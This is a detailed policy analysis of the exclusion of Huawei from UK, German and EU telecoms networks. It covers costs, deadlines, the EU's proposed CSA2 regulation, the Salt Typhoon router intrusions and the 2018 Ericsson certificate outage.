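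Huawei had been able to manage the American sanctions imposed in May 2019 because they generally covered products with more than 25% American content, and it had stockpiled parts and replaced some American components with chips of its own design. On 15 May 2020 the US extended the restrictions to those chips. Chipmakers now needed a licence to supply Huawei with chips it had designed if they used any controlled American technology to make them. Since almost all chipmaking uses American tools, the NCSC concluded that nobody could legally make Huawei's chips.

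The new rule undermined inspection as well as supply. The centre belonged to Huawei's UK company, which was on the US list, so Huawei might not have been able to send the centre equipment or designs. Huawei and the NCSC solved this in November 2020 by moving the centre into a separate company.

The products were a bigger problem. To keep selling, Huawei would have to rebuild its equipment around other firms' processors or create a chip industry free of American technology. The NCSC doubted that Huawei could rebuild its equipment safely, given its engineering record. It thought that creating a chip industry would normally take decades, and that a rushed attempt would produce equipment made with "unknown and untested tools". The centre would have to examine those tools too, and it could not recruit enough specialists to do it.

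The US aimed at Huawei's chip supply, but as a side effect British inspectors could no longer expect to vouch for the company's future equipment, which led Britain to exclude it too. This official explanation is credible because the NCSC had kept supporting inspection after the 2019 listing and changed its advice only after the 2020 rule. It is incomplete, because Conservative backbenchers were also pressing for faster removal, according to The Canary. The NCSC also expected Washington to keep tightening its rules until they worked, so an operator that stayed with Huawei would have depended on American policy as well as on Huawei.

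The NCSC considered removing Huawei from all fixed and mobile networks but concluded that the risks of doing so far outweighed those of keeping the equipment. It said that replacing so much in a short time would be "perilous" and would leave operators almost no capacity to improve their defences against other cyber threats, which it considered the most significant.

Ministers banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment after 31 December 2020 and ordered Huawei equipment to be removed from 5G networks by the end of 2027, according to the UK government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027*. Oliver Dowden, the minister responsible, told MPs that removing it faster would put the integrity of the network at risk (Parallel Parliament's *UK Telecommunications* (2020)).

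The government treated fibre broadband more leniently because Nokia and Huawei were the sector's only two major suppliers, and banning Huawei at once would have left one. It gave fibre operators a transition of up to two years to find alternatives. In mobile networks, it accepted a drop from three major suppliers to two, although the NCSC warned that having only two would reduce resilience and security.

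### What the decision was expected to cost

Dowden gave MPs a breakdown of the delays and costs, which Streetguide's *UK Telecommunications* (2020) reproduces. The January restrictions had already delayed 5G by a year and cost up to £1 billion. The purchase ban would add another year and up to £500 million. Removal by 2027 would add "hundreds of millions" and a further delay. He expected a total delay of two to three years and total costs of up to £2 billion.

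By this account, removing installed equipment was the smaller part of the cost. The January restrictions and the purchase ban together cost as much as £1.5 billion, which leaves about £500 million for removal. The timetable may be one reason. Vodafone had asked for at least five years, according to the IET's *Ericsson to replace Huawei in BT’s 5G infrastructure*, and operators got almost seven and a half. That gave them time to replace much of the equipment when they would have upgraded it anyway. Strand Consult argued that the political decision added even less cost, because 70% to 80% of existing radio equipment needed replacing regardless (TelecomLead's *Strand Consult views on Huawei’s equipment removal by BT and Vodafone*). The firm's figure covers European networks in general, and BT had more Huawei equipment than most.

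BT told the UK Parliament that Huawei supplied about two-thirds of its 4G radio network, as well as its 4G core. Vodafone put Huawei's share of its radio network at about a third. Their evidence also shows why a ban on 5G equipment affects older networks. Vodafone used one supplier for every generation of mobile technology at each base station, and BT had mostly bought Huawei's 5G equipment because Huawei's 4G equipment was already there. When an operator removes Huawei's 5G radio equipment, it usually makes sense to replace the 4G equipment too.

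BT's estimate was £500 million. TechRadar's *BT reportedly misses deadline to ditch Huawei kit*, from January 2024, dates that figure to four years earlier, when the government had just set the 35% cap, so the estimate may not include the full cost of the July decision. Both BT's figure and the government's are forecasts, so neither shows what operators eventually spent.

### Deadlines and progress

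Ministers needed a new law, the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021, to enforce the ban. In October 2022, 27 months after the announcement, they designated Huawei a high-risk vendor and sent 35 telecoms providers legally binding directions, each with 12 requirements (Ofcom's *Monitoring direction under s.105Z12 of the Communications Act 2003*). The UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued* lists the main deadlines.

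| Requirement | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Install no new Huawei equipment in 5G networks | Immediately, from October 2022 | No public count |
| Keep Huawei within 35% of the access network | July 2023 | BT said it met the limit |
| Remove Huawei from the core | January 2023, later moved to 31 December 2023 | BT missed it; Three and Virgin Media said they met it; Vodafone had no Huawei equipment in its core |
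| Remove Huawei from 5G networks | 31 December 2027 | BT says its 5G radio network is clear |

The government moved the core deadline after BT blamed Covid lockdowns for delays and its chief executive warned that rushing could cause outages (Fierce Network's *UK extends deadline to remove Huawei 5G core gear*). BT missed the later date too, and still depended on Huawei equipment for 2G and 3G services (ITPro's *BT misses key Huawei kit removal deadline*). Its competitors had much less to remove. Three had only a small amount of Huawei equipment (SiliconANGLE, 2024).

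BT missed the legal deadline for removing Huawei equipment from its core, the most sensitive part of its network. The government's response was mild. A spokesperson said only that it was working with operators to remove the equipment as quickly as possible without disrupting customers, and that full removal remained on track (ISPreview UK's *BT miss deadline to remove all Huawei kit from UK core network* (2024)).

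BT has moved faster on radio equipment. By March 2026 it had removed Huawei from its whole 5G radio network and most of its 4G network, according to The Mainstream's *BT CTO says Ericsson and Nokia stepped up after Huawei exit* (2026). That was 21 months before the deadline and less than six years after the announcement. "We've now removed that vendor from our 5G network and built it again," said Greg McCall, BT's chief technology officer.

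The position of VodafoneThree, the merged UK business of Vodafone and Three, is less clear. It signed an eight-year contract with Ericsson and Nokia in September 2025 (Bloomberg, *Vodafone Picks Ericsson, Nokia for £2 Billion Network Buildout*, 2025) and began installing a new generation of Ericsson radios in November 2026 (Jackson, *VodafoneThree begin UK rollout of new AI-ready 5G Massive MIMO mobile network*, 2026). The contract runs well past 2027, so it does not indicate when the company will remove its last Huawei radio.

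Ofcom, the telecoms regulator, collects progress information from the operators, but it reports to ministers, who enforce the rules. After its 2024 reports, the next was due in 2026 and another in 2028, after the final deadline. The public therefore has to rely mainly on what operators choose to announce. The UK has no equivalent of the FCC's regular published count of finished projects.

The replacements seem to work well, though the evidence is thin. McCall said that Ericsson and Nokia had improved considerably since they took over from Huawei. He also called BT's original Huawei network the "first and best" 5G network, so poor performance was evidently not the reason operators switched.

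Ben Poskaitis of the connectivity firm NetCov linked the replacement work to London's 5G falling behind that of other UK cities, according to Tarre (2026), in *Huawei swap-out blamed as London 5G lags UK rivals*. Operators in those other cities had to follow the same order, so the work can explain London's lag only if the city had more Huawei equipment or its equipment was harder to replace.

### The attempt to widen supply

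Dowden blamed a "global market failure" that had left the UK "dangerously reliant on too few vendors". The government responded by funding the development of new suppliers and setting a target for open radio equipment. The equipment on a conventional mobile mast usually comes from a single manufacturer because its parts use that company's proprietary connections. Open equipment uses shared standards, so an operator can combine one firm's radios with another's software, and a small company can sell one part without supplying the whole system.

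The main replacement contracts went to the two established suppliers, Ericsson and Nokia. Ericsson won BT's business in London, Edinburgh, Belfast, Cardiff and other large cities, where it was to carry about half of BT's 5G traffic, with Nokia carrying the rest (ITPro's *BT taps Ericsson to help it strip Huawei from 5G network*). Nokia became BT's largest equipment supplier and also replaced Huawei in its 2G and 4G networks (ITPro's *Nokia will replace Huawei as BT's largest 5G equipment provider*). In the VodafoneThree contract, Ericsson got 10,000 sites and Nokia 7,000.

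The timetable made it harder for new suppliers to enter the market. Operators had to choose replacements in 2020, when Ericsson and Nokia were the only other major suppliers to UK mobile networks. Operators that had just lost one supplier were unlikely to choose an unproven one for thousands of masts. Big radio contracts also last for years, so a newcomer whose equipment is ready later may have to wait for the next round of contracts.

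Smaller firms have had more success in management software and fibre. VodafoneThree has put management software from P.I. Works at the centre of its network overhaul (RCR Wireless' *VodafoneThree puts P.I. Works’ SMO at the center of network transformation* (2026)). In fibre, BT's network division Openreach had chosen Adtran as a third supplier by July 2020, although the NCSC expected it to need time to expand. Fibre operators had reason to find another supplier before dropping Huawei, because otherwise they would have had only Nokia. A government that wants more suppliers would probably do better to build them up before an exclusion than to fund them afterwards.

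Having more suppliers would also have reduced the risk of one faulty update affecting a large part of the country, which can happen when two companies supply nearly every mast. In 2018, for example, a failure in Ericsson software affected O2's customers.

### Inspection as an alternative to removal

Inspection by about 40 people found several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues in 2018 alone, and operators could act on them. Through inspection, the NCSC also came to understand Huawei's defects well enough to direct repairs itself, which it did in one case in 2019. Inspection cost far less than £2 billion and did not reduce the number of suppliers. The NCSC considered inspection the best way to manage the risk until the US changed its rules.

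An operator that replaces Huawei with Ericsson also loses knowledge, because it swaps equipment with known faults for equipment that the centre never examined. The British government partly recognised this in the 2021 Act, which imposes security duties on operators whoever their supplier is. The NCSC expected those duties to improve every vendor's equipment.

Inspection did not get Huawei to change. The NCSC first demanded proper control of Huawei's build process in 2010. The centre reported the same problems in 2016, when Huawei rejected its findings, and again in 2018. Ten years of inspection produced verified matches for eight builds, while Huawei kept delivering new software. The board fairly described its discoveries as a sign that the system was working, but the system was also meant to make the equipment safer.

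Inspection also depends on other people's cooperation. In 2020 Huawei was late in delivering six of the nine hardware items that the centre requested, although the board found that this did not affect the centre's work. A contract dispute that year also limited the NCSC's freedom to choose what to examine. American sanctions delayed the centre's purchases of testing tools and could have ended its work.

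The stronger objection is that inspection cannot address dependence on a supplier. An operator could not have learned from code review whether Huawei would still be able to make chips in 2022, or whether the US would let Huawei repair equipment already in place. The NCSC was concerned enough about repairs to recommend that the UK develop its own ability to maintain Huawei equipment.

That makes inspection a poor substitute for exclusion where the main worry is a foreign government's power over a supplier. But inspection is still necessary while an exclusion is under way. The 2020 decision left Huawei equipment in UK networks for years, and in 2021 the NCSC still considered the centre essential to managing it. According to Total Telecom's *Concerns raised over government transparency relating to Huawei*, the government has not published the oversight board's report since 2021, and it is unclear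 whether the board still writes one. The public can therefore no longer judge how well the equipment is being managed.

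## Germany and the European Union: from voluntary guidance to binding phase-outs

The British government could order its operators to remove Huawei because it is responsible for national security. But the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, so for six years the EU could only recommend what governments should do about high-risk suppliers. In January 2026 the Commission proposed CSA2, its revision of the Cybersecurity Act, which would make removal compulsory.

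### The 2020 toolbox

The EU launched its 5G toolbox, a list of measures that member states agreed to consider, in the same week that Britain announced its 35% cap on Huawei. According to TechInformed, the measures include applying "relevant restrictions for high-risk suppliers" and making sure that operators don't depend on one vendor. Fortune (2020) reported that the toolbox also proposed stricter screening of foreign investment in 5G and possible anti-dumping duties on companies that benefit from state subsidies. The toolbox did not ban Huawei, and each government decided for itself which suppliers were high-risk, which parts of the network to protect and how quickly to act.

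The results varied widely. In a June 2023 progress report, the Commission found that 24 member states had passed or were preparing laws to restrict suppliers, but only 10 had used them. Denmark's operators have replaced their Chinese equipment, while Spain has decided to keep Huawei in its mobile networks, according to El Español's *Alemania allana el camino para expulsar a Huawei* (2026). Cullen International reported that the Commission was unhappy with these differences and announced that it would look for ways to speed up progress.

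### Germany's agreement with its operators

Germany and Spain are the two EU countries most exposed to Chinese suppliers, according to El Español. Germany's exposure is mainly in radio equipment, and Strand Consult estimates that 46,000 sites there have Huawei 5G radios.

In July 2024 Deutsche Telekom, Vodafone and Telefónica Germany agreed with the German government to remove Huawei and ZTE from their 5G core networks by the end of 2026. They also agreed to replace the two companies' management systems in the access and transport networks by the end of 2029. Operators use this software to configure, monitor and update thousands of base stations from one place.

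Replacing that software is a sensible priority, because anyone who controlled it could disrupt a large part of the network at once. But the agreement leaves Huawei's radios on the masts, and they would still run its software and need its updates and spare parts, so most of the dependence would remain. The replacement software also has to work with those radios, and Huawei has little reason to help a competitor with that.

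The first deadline is less than four weeks away, and it is unclear whether all three operators will meet it. As in Britain, there is no regular public count of progress.

The government is preparing to go further. In early November 2026 *Handelsblatt* reported that the interior ministry was working on a ban on Chinese network technology, according to Telecompaper's *German Weekly*. The federal network regulator has drafted a security catalogue that would class every function of a 5G base station as critical, which could force Huawei and ZTE out of the radio network (dasTECHNO's *Huawei-Verbot im 5G-Netz* (2026)). The classification matters because German law allows the interior ministry to prohibit critical components.

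If the EU law passes in 2027, its telecoms deadline would probably fall in 2030 or 2031. Operators that planned their spending around the 2024 agreement could then waste money by installing new management software in 2029 for radios they would have to scrap a year or two later.

### How the January 2026 proposal would work

CSA2 is a regulation, so it would apply directly in every member state. Riigikantselei's *Küberturvalisuse eelnõude pakett* (2026), a file of the Estonian Government Office, reproduces the text. For most sectors, a ban would take five steps:

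1. **Risk assessment.** The Commission or at least three member states ask a group of national cybersecurity authorities to assess a supply chain. The group has six months, according to Access Partnership's *Protecting the ICT supply chain*.
2. **Country designation.** The Commission decides whether a country outside the EU poses a serious and structural non-technical risk. One criterion is whether actors under that country's control have caused cybersecurity incidents.
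3. **Key assets.** The Commission identifies the information and communications technology (ICT) that matters most in the sector. It considers how essential the asset is, whether an incident could cause serious disruption or leak data, and whether only a few suppliers make it.
4. **List of suppliers.** The Commission checks where suppliers are based and who controls them. Control includes having executive management in the designated country, according to Cullen International. If a supplier doesn't answer the Commission's questions in time, the Commission may assume that the country controls it.
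5. **Ban or lesser measures.** The Commission can prohibit certain types of organisation from using listed suppliers' components in key assets. It must first consider the economic effects and whether alternatives exist, allow a transition period, and review the measure at least every three years.

Much of this would not apply to telecoms, because the proposal itself lists the key assets of mobile, fixed and satellite networks and requires operators to remove high-risk suppliers from them. The three years for mobile operators would start when the Commission publishes the relevant list of suppliers, not when the law passes, as GSMA Intelligence assumes.

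A supplier from a designated country could ask for an exemption. It would pay a fee, present evidence of its planned safeguards, and get an answer within nine months. The Commission could set a time limit on an exemption and require regular outside audits.

National authorities would enforce the rules. They could inspect sites and demand a machine-readable list of a product's components and subcomponents. This goes further than the American reimbursement programme, which relies first on carriers' own certifications.

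### What the member states have changed

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must both approve the proposal. Parliament assigned it to its industry committee. Spain's Socialists oppose Parliament's plan to exclude Huawei, according to El Español. Strand Consult expected adoption to take 12 to 18 months, which would put it in 2027.

Governments have already weakened the text. A draft that Reuters saw would make the 36-month deadline flexible, depending on the security risk, the state of the network and the available alternatives (Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*). Kitson, citing Politico, reported that around the end of November 2026 governments also dropped the power to designate countries because they feared economic retaliation from Beijing. The China Chamber of Commerce to the EU welcomed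 the change. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, argued that refusing to name adversaries could reduce the EU's geopolitical influence.

This change affects the whole telecoms phase-out, because under the January text the Commission could put a company on the telecoms list only if the company was based in a designated country or controlled from one. Without designation, the Commission needs other grounds for listing Huawei. The January text already allowed the Commission, in exceptional circumstances, to ban a specific foreign company that posed a significant non-technical risk to at least three member states, without designating a country. Governments now want regulators to focus on individual companies.

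Naming companies is closer to the British approach and probably easier to defend to Beijing. It is slower, though, because officials must make a case against each supplier. That would matter little for mobile networks, where the main targets are Huawei and ZTE. In markets where new suppliers appear every year, such as AI, a list of named companies could easily fall out of date.

### Legal objections

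One objection is that the EU lacks the power to pass such a law. Hogan Lovells says the proposal goes beyond what EU law has traditionally understood as cybersecurity, and that the EU has never before used a binding instrument to restrict trade in critical sectors' ICT supply chains on geopolitical and national security grounds. Critics can also argue that national security is the responsibility of the member states.

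The Commission bases the proposal on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national laws so that the internal market works. The 2019 Cybersecurity Act has the same legal basis. The Commission argues that different national rules on suppliers fragment the market and leave some countries more vulnerable, which can also affect other countries.

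That argument is strong for telecoms, where national rules clearly differ and several operators run networks in more than one country. It is weaker for sectors where few governments have restricted suppliers, because there is less to harmonise. EU courts accept Article 114 laws that prevent future differences between national rules, but only if those differences are likely to arise.

The Chinese government objects that the plan has no factual basis, politicises cybersecurity and violates market principles, according to MLex's *China pushes back on EU plan to phase out 'high-risk' ICT suppliers* (2026). The plan names no country or company, as Agence Europe's *Revision of Cybersecurity Act already drawing criticism from China and Huawei* noted, and its criteria would apply to any non-EU country. A supplier can pose a risk without proof of past sabotage, but that makes a fair procedure more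 important.

The procedure is the proposal's weak point. In June 2026 the Dutch justice minister, David van Weel, told his parliament that the criteria for designating countries and suppliers were not clear or detailed enough (Xinhua's *EU cybersecurity revision could cost the Netherlands up to 2.2 bln euros* (2026)). A supplier that may be listed has a right to be heard, but only on where it is based and who owns and controls it. To get an exemption, it must show that its safeguards "ensure the absence of any possible exercise of undue interference" by its home state, a standard no company could meet if it is read literally.

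Operators object that the proposed law is disproportionate. Connect Europe and GSMA Europe's *Joint views on the CSA2 proposal* (2026) argued that it overlooks investment cycles and the practical difficulty of replacing so much technology. For most sectors, the Commission would have to consider costs and alternatives before imposing a ban. The January text requires no such check for telecoms, because the law itself imposes the phase-out. The flexible deadline that governments want would partly fix this.

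### Solar inverters

Solar inverters are the first real test of these ideas outside telecoms. An inverter converts the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that the grid uses. It is often connected to the internet so that the manufacturer can monitor and update it, and Chinese companies, including Huawei, make many of the inverters in Europe. Switching off one household's inverter does little harm, but switching off a very large number at once could destabilise the grid, because operators have to balance supply and demand from second to second.

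Lithuania restricted access instead of replacing equipment. Since May 2025 it has barred remote access from China, and from other countries it regards as threats, to the control systems of solar, wind and storage sites above 100 kilowatts. Owners can keep their hardware, which costs far less than replacing it, and the ban removes the most direct way to shut down many sites together. It does not address functions hidden in the device, such as a timer, or dependence on the manufacturer for parts. It also leaves out small rooftop systems, whose owners are the least able to secure them.

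CSA2 would allow the same approach across the EU. Instead of a ban, the Commission could require an energy company to disable remote access, separate parts of its network, have its equipment tested or buy from more suppliers. But there is no date for any of this. Strand Consult expects the 17 sectors other than telecoms to go through an assessment process similar to the one that produced the toolbox. In telecoms, six years passed between the toolbox and a proposal for binding rules.

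### AI services and data-centre equipment

The proposal's articles on bans and other measures do not mention AI, so no AI model or chip would fall under an automatic phase-out like the one for telecoms. But the Commission could identify key assets in any of the proposal's 18 sectors, including digital infrastructure, which covers cloud providers and data centres.

Hosted AI services would be the easiest to restrict. The Commission could prohibit organisations in a sector from transferring data to non-EU countries or having it processed remotely there. A hospital could then no longer send patient records to a model running in China. The wording covers any non-EU country, so it could also affect services run in the United States. But the Commission would have to base the measure on a risk found in an assessment, and cutting off American services would be much harder politically.

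How the proposal would apply to open-weight models is less clear. Operators could not "use, install or integrate in any form" a listed supplier's components, or products containing them, in key assets. If officials decided that model weights are an ICT component, the ban could cover a European product built on a listed Chinese developer's model, even if the product ran entirely on the customer's machines. But the proposal also lists on-device processing as a way to reduce risk, which favours running a model locally over using a hosted one.

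Servers, storage and network equipment fit the proposal best. When telecoms operators estimated the cost of removal for GSMA Intelligence, they already included storage and the infrastructure that runs their core networks' software. For other data centres, the Commission would first have to go through the general steps, including checking whether alternatives exist. The Commission describes its planned Cloud and AI Development Act as a response to the lack of competitive EU cloud services large enough for highly critical uses.

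### What the estimates measure

The table sets out what each of the main estimates for CSA2 covers.

| Estimate | Who wrote or paid for it | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | The proposal's author | Mobile networks, three years | €10.2–12.9 billion |
| GSMA Intelligence | Seven operator groups | Mobile, fixed and transport networks | €30–40 billion |
| KPMG, telecoms only | China Chamber of Commerce to the EU | Losses of telecoms operators and related businesses, 2026–2030 | About €57.4 billion |
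| KPMG, all sectors | China Chamber of Commerce to the EU | Direct and wider losses, 2026–2030 | €367.8 billion |
| SEO Amsterdam Economics | Netherlands China Business Council | Losses of Dutch businesses in the first year | €0.29–2.2 billion |

The industry's 2019 estimate of €55 billion predates both the toolbox and CSA2, so it is not an estimate of the cost of either.

The KPMG total is so large partly because most of it covers losses other than replacing equipment. The China Chamber of Commerce to the EU puts direct losses at just over €100 billion and indirect losses, such as rebuilding systems, at €80 billion. About half of the total is therefore wider economic damage, which is much harder to estimate. In the Dutch study, the highest figure is more than seven times the lowest, which shows how much such estimates depend on assumptions.

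GSMA Intelligence objects that the Commission's figure doesn't use operators' data and leaves out fixed networks, although the law would cover them. The European Parliament's research service found that the Commission had made a strong case for reform but left gaps in its analysis (Digital Watch's *EPRS reveals critical Cybersecurity Act impact assessment gaps*). Strand Consult considers the Commission's figure broadly consistent with the experience of countries that have already replaced their equipment.

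Strand Consult's and GSMA Intelligence's estimates for Germany are not far apart. Strand Consult's figures give €2.3 billion for 5G radios alone. GSMA Intelligence's mobile estimate, which also includes the core and other systems, implies about €3 to €4 billion if Germany's share of EU mobile connections matches its share of the EU's population, a little under a fifth.

### How much was due for replacement anyway

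The largest disagreement is about equipment that operators would have replaced without a ban. GSMA Intelligence describes the whole €30 to €40 billion as additional cost, and its account of its method does not mention subtracting normal replacement. Yet it also reports that operators already plan to spend nearly €42 billion between 2027 and 2030 on the kinds of equipment the law would restrict, and some of that money would surely have replaced ageing Huawei equipment.

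If equipment lasts L years, its ages are evenly spread, and the deadline is T years away, a share T/L will wear out before the deadline and cost nothing extra to replace. Operators must replace the rest early and lose its remaining years of use. The lost value is (L − T)² / (2L²) of the full replacement bill. The table applies this formula to GSMA Intelligence's central estimate of €35 billion, assuming a ten-year life.

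| Time until deadline | Due for replacement anyway | Spending brought forward | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 30% | €24.5 billion | €8.6 billion |
| 5 years | 50% | €17.5 billion | €4.4 billion |
| 7.5 years (the UK's timetable) | 75% | €8.8 billion | €1.1 billion |

These figures are rough, and the equipment in real networks isn't evenly spread in age. Much of Europe's 5G equipment dates from 2019 or later. A radio installed in 2021 would be nine years old in 2030, but an operator that bought Huawei radios last year would lose far more. Strand Consult has little sympathy for such operators, arguing that they have had fair warning since 2019.

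The lost value is the better measure of what the ban costs the economy. The GSMA Intelligence study lists write-offs among the costs it leaves out, so readers might add them to the full bill. That would count the same loss twice, because the new equipment will last for years after the old equipment would have worn out.

Operators still have to find the cash, however, and bringing the spending forward will strain their budgets. The chief executives of 17 European operators warned in a joint statement that removing the equipment could drain the money for 5G and 6G and disrupt services (Science and Technology Daily, *Cybersecurity Rules Shouldn't Undermine Europe's 5G, 6G Buildout*, 2026). GSMA Intelligence estimates that Europe is already €205 billion short of the investment it needs for first-class networks.

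### Prices after an exclusion

GSMA Intelligence also expects the remaining suppliers to raise prices by 24% for mobile equipment, 19% for fixed and 10% for transport. To estimate these increases, it applies a standard merger-control test as if Huawei's competitors had merged with Huawei and taken over its customers. The increases would add about €24 billion to operators' costs through 2035.

The test assumes that no new suppliers enter the market and that existing ones don't compete harder for the contracts Huawei loses. That is a fair assumption over a few years, since British operators gave their main replacement contracts to Ericsson and Nokia, but it is less convincing over nine. The price increases also apply to the planned €42 billion, which presumably includes some of the same replacements as the €35 billion, so adding the two results would overstate the cost.

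The European Commission sees a benefit in the same spending, which it expects to increase investment in trusted suppliers by up to €2 billion a year. Operators would pay this money to companies such as Ericsson and Nokia, and the articles that impose the phase-out provide no funding. In the United States, many small carriers could not finish replacing their equipment while the government covered only about two-fifths of their costs. Deutsche Telekom and Orange can borrow far more easily than a rural American carrier, but smaller European operators may face the same problem without any subsidy.

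## Networks without Huawei: the Salt Typhoon intrusions and the 2018 Ericsson outage

Excluding a vendor leaves operators with equipment from suppliers that their governments accept. The largest American carriers already relied on such suppliers in 2024, when investigators found Chinese hackers inside their networks. Huawei is absent from the North American radio market, according to Nokiamob's *Huawei overtakes Nokia outside China as Open RAN stalls*, and most of its American customers were small rural carriers.

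Security companies call the hackers Salt Typhoon. Gallagher (2026), in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*, reports that they entered at least nine major American telecoms and broadband companies, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen.

### How the intruders worked

The NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the main official account, *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), which agencies from 12 other countries also signed. It attributes the campaign to hackers working for the Chinese state and links it to at least three Chinese companies that serve China's military and intelligence services. The agencies avoid the name Salt Typhoon because the activity they describe overlaps only partly with what security companies track under it.

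The intruders concentrated on routers, the devices that direct traffic within and between networks. The agencies describe roughly this sequence:

1. **Getting in.** The intruders exploited publicly known flaws in devices that faced the internet. With one flaw in Cisco's router software, they could skip the login check on the administration page and create their own administrator account. With a second, they gained full control of the device.
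2. **Staying in.** They added their own addresses to the router's list of permitted visitors, opened extra ports for remote access and installed their own login keys.
3. **Spreading.** They used credentials that carriers' automated tools rely on to log in to other devices. They also crossed the private connections that link providers to each other and to their customers.
4. **Collecting.** They made routers copy traffic and send it out through hidden tunnels. Logs sometimes recorded their activity as coming from inside the network.

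The flaws the agencies list were in products from Cisco, Ivanti and Palo Alto Networks, all American companies. One of the Cisco flaws has been public since 2018. The agencies had not seen the intruders use a zero-day, a flaw that has no fix yet because its maker doesn't know about it or has only just learned of it. They described the weaknesses as avoidable, so better maintenance would have blocked many of the intrusions they investigated.

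That explanation may not cover every carrier. The same agencies called the intruders' first way in "a critical information gap" and asked victims for more details.

### What they took

In November 2024 the FBI and CISA confirmed that the hackers had stolen customers' call records and accessed the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. According to Gallagher, the targets included Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate. The hackers also copied information that American law enforcement had requested under court orders. A foreign intelligence service could use such requests to learn which of its people the US was watching.

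The campaign had been running since at least 2021 when the American intrusions became public in autumn 2024, though the hackers may have spent much less time in any one carrier. The agencies named the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and other areas around the world as affected. SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) put the number of compromised companies in the hundreds.

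T-Mobile largely escaped the Salt Typhoon intrusions. Its security team spent months looking for suspicious activity, found a compromised system in a data centre in Bellevue, Washington, and cut its cable. T-Mobile was as free as its competitors to buy Cisco routers, and SC Media credits early detection for the outcome. This is only one case, but it suggests that close monitoring can limit the damage even after an intruder gets in.

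### What regulators did

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) requires American carriers to build networks that the police can tap with a court order. In January 2025 the FCC ruled that the Act also requires carriers to secure their networks against unlawful access and interception. According to TLP's *FCC Releases Adopted Order on Reconsideration Rescinding the CALEA Declaratory Ruling* (2025), the ruling suggested that a carrier could break the law by failing to adopt certain security practices. The FCC also proposed detailed rules on managing cyber risk.

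The FCC, under a new chairman, withdrew both in November 2025 in a 2–1 party-line vote, TechSpot reported. The FCC (2025) called the ruling unlawful and ineffective, and said carriers had strengthened their security during months of talks with the agency. Commissioner Gomez (2025) wrote in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* that the attack had shown "just how few incentives exist" for companies to fix the weaknesses behind it.

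The FCC may be right about the law, which Congress wrote to guarantee that wiretaps were possible. But its other argument depends on what carriers told or showed it in those talks. By contrast, small carriers replacing Huawei equipment must document the work and usually accept an inspection.

Congress has not filled the gap, though in September 2026 senators Mark Warner and Ted Cruz introduced a bill that would create voluntary security practices and an optional certification, according to The Record's *Lawmakers introduce bill for voluntary telecom cyber rules after Salt Typhoon hacks*. A voluntary scheme would mostly attract companies like T-Mobile, whose team did this kind of work without a legal order.

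In June 2022 a report that CISA had commissioned found "major structural vulnerabilities" in American phone networks, and CISA kept it from the public for four years. Senator Ron Wyden, who wants mandatory standards, says that an earlier warning would have given Congress time to impose them and that publication in 2022 could have prevented the hacks. The second claim is probably too strong, because the campaign had begun by 2021. One weakness in the report was SS7, an old protocol that phone networks use to exchange messages. Former officials told Gallagher that the hackers used SS7 for some early reconnaissance but not to get in, so fixing it alone would not have kept them out. Broader rules on patching and monitoring might have shortened the time they had access.

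Meanwhile, the government kept extending its exclusions. In April 2026 the FCC proposed to stop carriers from connecting their networks to companies on the Covered List without its permission. In August *Stranger Pings* (2026), by the House Select Committee on China, described a gap in an earlier exclusion. Between 2019 and 2022, the FCC had revoked or refused the licences of three Chinese state-owned carriers, China Telecom, China Unicom and China Mobile. This stopped them selling regulated phone services but didn't require them to remove equipment, and all three still had routers and connections in American data centres. China Telecom had replaced about three-quarters of the Huawei transmission equipment in its US network and was still running the rest.

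The committee also looked for a link to Salt Typhoon. Over four days in September 2024, China Mobile's international network appeared at least 192 times in the routes to servers that the hackers used. This is weak evidence, because international networks routinely carry other people's traffic, and the committee did not claim that staff knew of the operation. *US Congress ‘Salt Typhoon’ report politicizes cybersecurity, lacks technical evidence* (Chen, 2026) reports that Chinese experts told the state-run Global Times that the accusations had no factual basis. The committee's finding about the equipment is much stronger, because it rests largely on the companies' own records and sworn interviews. An order that bars a company from selling a service can leave its hardware connected for years.

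### An expired certificate

Trusted equipment can also fail without an attacker. At 4:30 am on 6 December 2018, O2's mobile data service stopped working across the UK. The fault was in Ericsson software in the core network, which keeps track of phones as they move and manages their data connections. Ofcom's *O2 network outage* (2019) records that the outage lasted almost 23 hours and affected all of O2's 25 million direct customers, as well as customers of smaller brands that use its network. At times people could not make calls or receive messages either.

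The cause was a security certificate, a small digital file that software uses to check that something is genuine. Someone normally renews certificates before they expire, but Ericsson had hardcoded this one, meaning it was written into the program itself, and O2 did not know it was there. When it expired, the software failed. Engineers took about 12 hours to find a fix, then restored service in stages to avoid overloading the network.

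The same fault hit SoftBank in Japan. iTnews' *Expired Ericsson cert causes UK and Japan mega outages* reported that it affected tens of millions of subscribers across the two networks, and Tech Monitor (2018) reported an estimate of 11 affected countries.

Ofcom found that O2 had not broken the rules. O2 had a contract that covered testing, and Ofcom considered O2's test procedures robust, but they were not designed to catch this kind of error. Ofcom concluded that further precautions would not have been technically or commercially feasible at the time. It now asks operators how they manage certificates, which should catch the same mistake but not other unexpected ones.

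An operator could therefore choose a trusted supplier, test its software properly and still lose its whole data network overnight. But excluding Huawei didn't cause the outage, because O2 chose Ericsson's software before Britain restricted Huawei, and Huawei's code could just as easily have contained a hardcoded certificate.

The fault was in two versions of Ericsson's software, and not every customer lost service. Telstra, a large Australian customer, told iTnews that it was unaffected. Two operators with the same supplier are less likely to fail together if they run different versions. The five versions of Huawei's 5G base station software in Britain made inspection harder, but they also made it less likely that one bad release would affect every operator.

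### Fewer suppliers, larger failures

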